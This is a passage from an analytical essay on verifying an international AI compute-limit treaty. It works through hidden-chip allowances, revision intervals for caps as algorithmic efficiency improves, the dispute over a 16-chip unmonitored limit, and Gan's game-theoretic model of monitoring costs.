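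A member of the AI Futures Project says restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, but would consider them if there were enough political will. Another participant asks what secrecy would achieve once officials from both countries worked in each other's laboratories. Both governments would then have the efficient method, and they are best able to hide chips. The commenter who proposed the penalties accepts that this would still be very bad, but values any delay.

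In the formula, such penalties would reduce the leaked share q for small groups and third countries but leave it near 1 for the two governments. In the 38-month example, a group with 1,000 hidden chips would have a breakout time of 317 years at signing. If it received every gain, its breakout time would fall below a year after 5.2 years with the requirement falling threefold a year, or after 2.5 years with it falling tenfold. Guarding methods from small groups would therefore matter little in the first years of an agreement and a great deal later. The parties would still have to start guarding them early, because they can publish a guarded method later but cannot take back a published one.

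## Setting and revising a cap when the requirement keeps falling

The required compute will probably keep falling after the parties sign, whether or not laboratories publish their methods, so a limit that is safe on the first day will later be too high. The parties can either set the limit low enough at the start to last for the whole agreement or lower it over time. Both options follow from the breakout formula.

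### How many hidden chips the parties can afford to miss

If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, it stands at C0 × r^(−N) after N years. A covert project with speed P then needs that amount divided by P, and the parties want the result to be at least the warning time needed, D:

C0 × r^(−N) / P ≥ D, which gives P ≤ C0 × r^(−N) / D.

Dividing P by the speed one chip achieves in practice gives a number of chips. In the worked example, the forbidden capability takes 5×10^27 FLOP at signing and an H100 runs at half its top speed. If the parties need a year of warning, they can miss up to 317,000 hidden chips on the first day.

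| How long breakout time must stay above a year | Allowance if the requirement falls 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing day only | 317,000 chips | 317,000 | 317,000 |
| 1 year | 106,000 | 32,000 | 5,300 |
| 2 years | 35,000 | 3,200 | 88 |
| 3 years | 12,000 | 320 | 1 |
| 5 years | 1,300 | 3 | under 1 |
| 10 years | 5 | under 1 | under 1 |

The allowance covers all the hidden chips that one project can use together, while a chip cap applies to each site. Negotiators can write a cap into the treaty and pay for inspections, but they can only estimate how many chips a rival has hidden. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the allowance drops to 10,000 chips after 3.1 years and to 1,000 after 5.2 years. At tenfold a year, it reaches those levels after 1.5 and 2.5 years, and at sixtyfold, after ten months and 1.4 years. Scher and colleagues are no longer sure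 that intelligence services would find a site of 1,000 chips, so from then on a single site that might go undetected could hold enough chips to break the agreement.

If the parties could respond in six months instead of a year, every number in the table would double. An error in C0 has a larger effect, because an estimate ten times too high makes every allowance ten times too large.

### How often the parties have to revise the limits

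If M is the margin just after a revision (the breakout time divided by the warning time needed), the longest safe interval before the next revision is

log(M) / log(r) years.

| Margin after a revision | Longest interval at 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 months | 2.1 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.0 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 5.7 months | 3.2 months |
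| 5 | 17.6 months | 8.4 months | 4.7 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 12 months | 6.7 months |

The interval has to include the time it takes to carry out a revision. If a lower cap came with the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for moving chip clusters, a margin of two would run out before that deadline at the tenfold rate. At the threefold rate, it would leave less than four months to notice the problem and agree on a new cap.

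An undisclosed fivefold efficiency gain would reduce a tenfold margin to twofold. If the requirement falls threefold a year, that would cut the safe interval from 25 months to under eight.

The draft calls for a review conference every three years. For a limit to last that long without revision, its margin would have to be a factor of 27 if the requirement falls threefold a year, 1,000 if it falls tenfold and 216,000 if it falls sixtyfold. Scher and colleagues say that three years may be too long, and their draft also lets officials change the limits between conferences.

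The parties would have to choose how often to meet without knowing r, and published estimates of it range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. If they meet too seldom, a rival could break out before anyone responds, which is worse than wasting some effort on extra meetings. They therefore have reason to plan for a rate near the top of the range until measurements support a lower one.

### The dispute over the 16-chip limit

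The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitoring. One commenter thought this too strict. The largest training runs at the time used about 5×10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s at half speed would need

5×10^26 / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25×10^10 seconds,

or 1,981 years, far longer than anyone expects the ban to last. The commenter argued that since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the parties could safely let a small cluster come somewhat closer to them. If algorithms improved tenfold and the parties wanted a small cluster to need about 50 years to reach the frontier of the day, they could allow 64 chips.

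The figure of 1,981 years holds only for the methods available when the commenter calculated it. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after 6.9 years the same 16 chips could match that run in one year. At tenfold a year this would take 3.3 years, and at sixtyfold 1.9. The tenfold improvement that the commenter allowed for would arrive after 2.1 years, one year or under seven months, respectively. Another reader pointed out that the past 50 years had brought much more than a tenfold gain.

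| Years until this could match a run of 5×10^26 FLOP | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 unmonitored chips working for a year | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 16 unmonitored chips working for a year | 6.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| A monitored run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| A run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

Setting the cap at 16 chips instead of 64 therefore gains 15 months at the threefold rate and four months at the sixtyfold rate. The third row matters more for the draft as a whole. Even if nobody hid any chips, a legal run could eventually produce a model as strong as the one from the largest run of the commenter's day, unless the parties also lowered the training threshold. Another reader noted that memory limits would delay the outcomes in the two rows about unmonitored chips.

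A member of the team behind the draft replied that the disagreement came mostly from using different targets. The commenter measured the cluster against 5×10^26 FLOP, while the draft uses 10^24, which is 500 times less. The team member also suggested counting 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100 and halves the 1,981 years.

Scher and colleagues chose the lower target because they think setting the threshold too high would do far more harm than setting it too low, and because a threshold below today's frontier leaves a buffer in case algorithms improve. As a precedent for limits below the existing maximum, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

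Their reasons for choosing 16 are more practical. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. They also say they picked 16 partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce. They call it "plausibly sufficient" when combined with the ban on research into better methods, and expect that it might have to come down, for example to eight. Halving the limit offsets only one halving of the compute requirement, which takes between two and eight months at the three rates. The choice of 16 therefore depends on the research ban, because a cut to eight would not make up for the ban failing.

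The commenter's argument has some merit, since a strict limit burdens people who pose no danger, and no model trained with 10^24 FLOP has shown a catastrophic ability. But the commenter and the drafters both treated the compute requirement as nearly fixed when it was falling, and the commenter's whole margin depended on that assumption.

### Who would lower the limits

Under the draft, the technical body is responsible for proposing changes. The Executive Council appoints its head, the Director-General, who can lower the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if delay would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China could each veto it.

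The evidence for changing the cap would come mostly from tests of models trained with approval. Scher and colleagues also want the technical body to watch for better ways of using old models. A new prompting method could make an existing system much more capable on some critical task without any training, and a limit on training FLOP would not account for that gain.

Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as a strength, since no party acting alone can loosen the rules under short-term pressure. They do not discuss how it also helps a country that wants a weaker agreement. When the requirement is falling, a cap that stays the same becomes looser every month, so that country only has to refuse to approve reductions.

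The parties could avoid a veto over each reduction by writing a schedule into the treaty, so that the limits fall every year unless both countries agree to stop. They would have to guess in advance how fast the requirement will fall. If the schedule assumed a threefold fall each year and the requirement actually fell tenfold, the limit would be 11 times too high after two years. If the schedule made the opposite mistake, the limit would be 11 times lower than necessary, which would burden small owners for no benefit. Letting the technical body correct the schedule in either direction would reduce both errors, but would bring back the veto.

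### What a lower limit costs

Scher and colleagues note that if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor must also shrink threefold a year to give the same assurance. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and a single H100 after two and a half. It would reach one chip after 14 months at the tenfold rate and after eight months at the sixtyfold rate.

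Each time the limit is lowered, it covers a new group of owners. The original limit mostly affects companies, universities and governments, but a single H100 cost only about $31,000 in 2025, so a lower limit would also affect owners of small clusters. They would have to move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider a mild burden because cloud customers already work that way. The draft requires only reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. It does not require a register of every chip because its drafters expect few chips to be outside monitored data centres. If the limit fell to two or three chips, states would probably need that register.

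The number of inspections would not grow with the number of sites. The draft allows 20 a year in each country, and the Executive Council can raise that limit only by consensus. A covert project with 10,000 chips needs ten sites if each holds 1,000 chips, 100 if each holds 100, and 625 if each holds 16. Training across so many sites is less efficient, but inspectors could visit only a small fraction of them, and would first have to distinguish them from a much larger number of sites with innocent owners.

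Lowering the limit in announced steps also warns owners whose clusters will be covered next. Scher and colleagues considered a staged start, in which states would declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days. They noted that the delay could give states more chances to hide chips. The draft forbids owners to split a cluster to escape the rule, but an owner who does so before a lower limit takes effect is hard to catch.

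None of this helps against a state that expels the inspectors and uses its declared chips. The allowance formula also applies to those chips, and in the worked example a million declared chips are already three times the first day's allowance. For this case, the draft lets the Executive Council limit the yearly production of AI chips, and its commentary suggests switches that would let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters. Chips that stop working when the inspectors leave would not count towards P if the state could not repair them.

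### When one consumer chip is enough

Barnett describes two ways in which better algorithms undermine a compute limit. Developers on monitored clusters become able to train a dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold allows, so the parties must lower the threshold. The model also comes within reach of clusters too small for anyone to monitor, so the parties must lower the cluster limit. This process ends when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model, which would probably defeat compute limits altogether.

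Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if they could.

Suppose a consumer card is a tenth as fast as an H100. In the worked example, it could reach the forbidden capability within a year once the requirement had fallen about 3.2-million-fold, which would take 13.6 years at the threefold rate, 6.5 years at tenfold and 3.7 years at sixtyfold. These dates are much less certain than the earlier ones. A 3.2-million-fold gain is more than a hundred times the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2014 to 2023, and a consumer card has little memory, so the model would also have to become far smaller.

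Nobody has shown that such a gain is possible. Scher and colleagues point out that current AI systems need much more data than humans do to learn comparable things, which is one reason to think large gains remain. It suggests that better learning methods exist, but not that researchers will find them soon or that the methods would run on a graphics card.

Barnett adds that the parties would have no reliable sign that they were close to the end point, so he advises governments to act early. A more immediate reason to do so is that the allowance will drop below the number of chips that inspectors can find long before one card is enough.

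### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

Even if inspectors could keep up, the countries might stop wanting to pay for them. Cooperation fails this way in Gan's model, in which a leader and a follower pause capability research while their compute keeps doubling every six months.

A follower that secretly resumes work does its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. It also learns from what the leader has already done, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from this learning. As the gap closes there is less to learn from the leader, so the follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag. If it starts later in the pause, it has more compute for its own research and catches up faster.

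The leader's response window is the time it has to discover the violation and restart. In the main example, restarting takes no time, so the window equals the follower's catch-up time. The window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later.

The rest of the model asks how much monitoring the countries will pay for. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time. A violator that is caught in time ends up in the race. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, a violator escapes notice for a window of w months with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay as long as

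1 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which means that m must be at least 0.383 / w. A shorter window therefore calls for more monitoring.

Pausing instead of racing raises each country's payoff by 1.5, and each unit of m, measured in findings a month, lowers it by 27. Neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Since m times the window must also be at least 0.383, both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

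| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors can still deter cheating, but both countries prefer to race because they value racing at 1 and cooperation at 0.70. Neither has cheated, and the visible gap between them has not changed.

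The date depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, and no evidence guides the payoffs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. The model also uses a fixed 12-month window to limit the leader's temptation to cheat. If that window also shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

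The result is weaker than the date suggests, for two reasons. First, the model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same calibration the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. Second, the monitoring that deters cheating is light. A would-be violator at the threshold would escape detection 68 percent of the time, and complies only because the gamble is not worth it. To hold its chance of success to 10 percent, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what either would pay for. With these payoffs, an agreement that has to prevent even one breakout would therefore fail Gan's cost test on the first day.

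### If better algorithms replace chip growth

In Gan's model, the window shrinks because the number of chips grows, and there is no separate term for better algorithms. Most AI agreements would restrict chips, so it matters how much of the result still holds when the number of chips is fixed and algorithms improve.

The simplest approach is to treat an efficiency gain as extra compute. A requirement that falls threefold a year is then equivalent to compute doubling every 7.6 months. This is slightly slower than in Gan's example, so cooperation would last somewhat beyond month 18.9. A tenfold fall is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months. Gan finds that cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 when compute doubles every three months, so it would end a little later than that at the tenfold rate and earlier at the sixtyfold rate. If chips kept doubling every six months while the requirement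 also fell threefold a year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, which is again close to the three-month case.

This translation is an inference and may not be exact. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute. Better training methods shorten the final training run proportionally, but they may help the earlier experiments by more or less than that.

Part of the result holds for both chips and algorithms without relying on the translation. Whenever a violator's potential grows while its visible position stays the same, the window shrinks and the monitoring needed to deter it rises. The shrinkage is harder to calculate for algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but not methods. However, a pause that really stopped research would stop algorithms from shrinking the window, whereas the countries in Gan's analysis lose the window even though they stop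 capability research.

### Whether repeated tightening breaks the agreement

A limit that must be lowered repeatedly may be harder to keep than one set once. Over a ten-year agreement, parties that restore a tenfold margin at each revision would have to tighten the limits four times if the requirement falls threefold a year, nine times if it falls tenfold and 17 times if it falls sixtyfold. With a twofold margin, they would have to do so 15, 33 or 59 times. Each revision needs the consent of both leading countries, affects owners the previous one did not, and gives an already unhappy government an occasion to leave. The draft lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice.

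Gan's model is the closest to a formal version of this objection. In it, the monitoring needed doubles in two years while the benefit of the pause stays the same, until the countries stop paying for the monitoring. Barnett adds the political objection that lower cluster limits make tracking more intrusive, which major powers may refuse to accept. A refusal would make hidden chips harder to find, so the other parties would need a larger margin just when they had lost the means to get it. The American and Soviet nuclear treaties offer less reassurance here, because neither side had to search for a weapon that became smaller every year.

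Gan also suggests remedies. The parties could agree from the start on a detection standard that tightens over time, or schedule an earlier end to the pause. They could commit both countries to the same amount of safety research and verify it, which in the example makes cooperation more valuable and extends it from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Repeated renewals might even help, because countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating. The model omits renewals, so it does not show which effect is larger.

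A strict limit at the start means fewer revisions later, but it places the heaviest burden on governments before they have any experience of the agreement. It also adds little time relative to that burden, whereas slowing the fall in the requirement lengthens every interval between revisions in proportion. If restrictions on research cut the yearly fall from threefold to 1.5-fold, each interval would be 2.7 times as long with the same chips and inspectors, and the ten-year agreement with a tenfold margin would need one revision instead of four.
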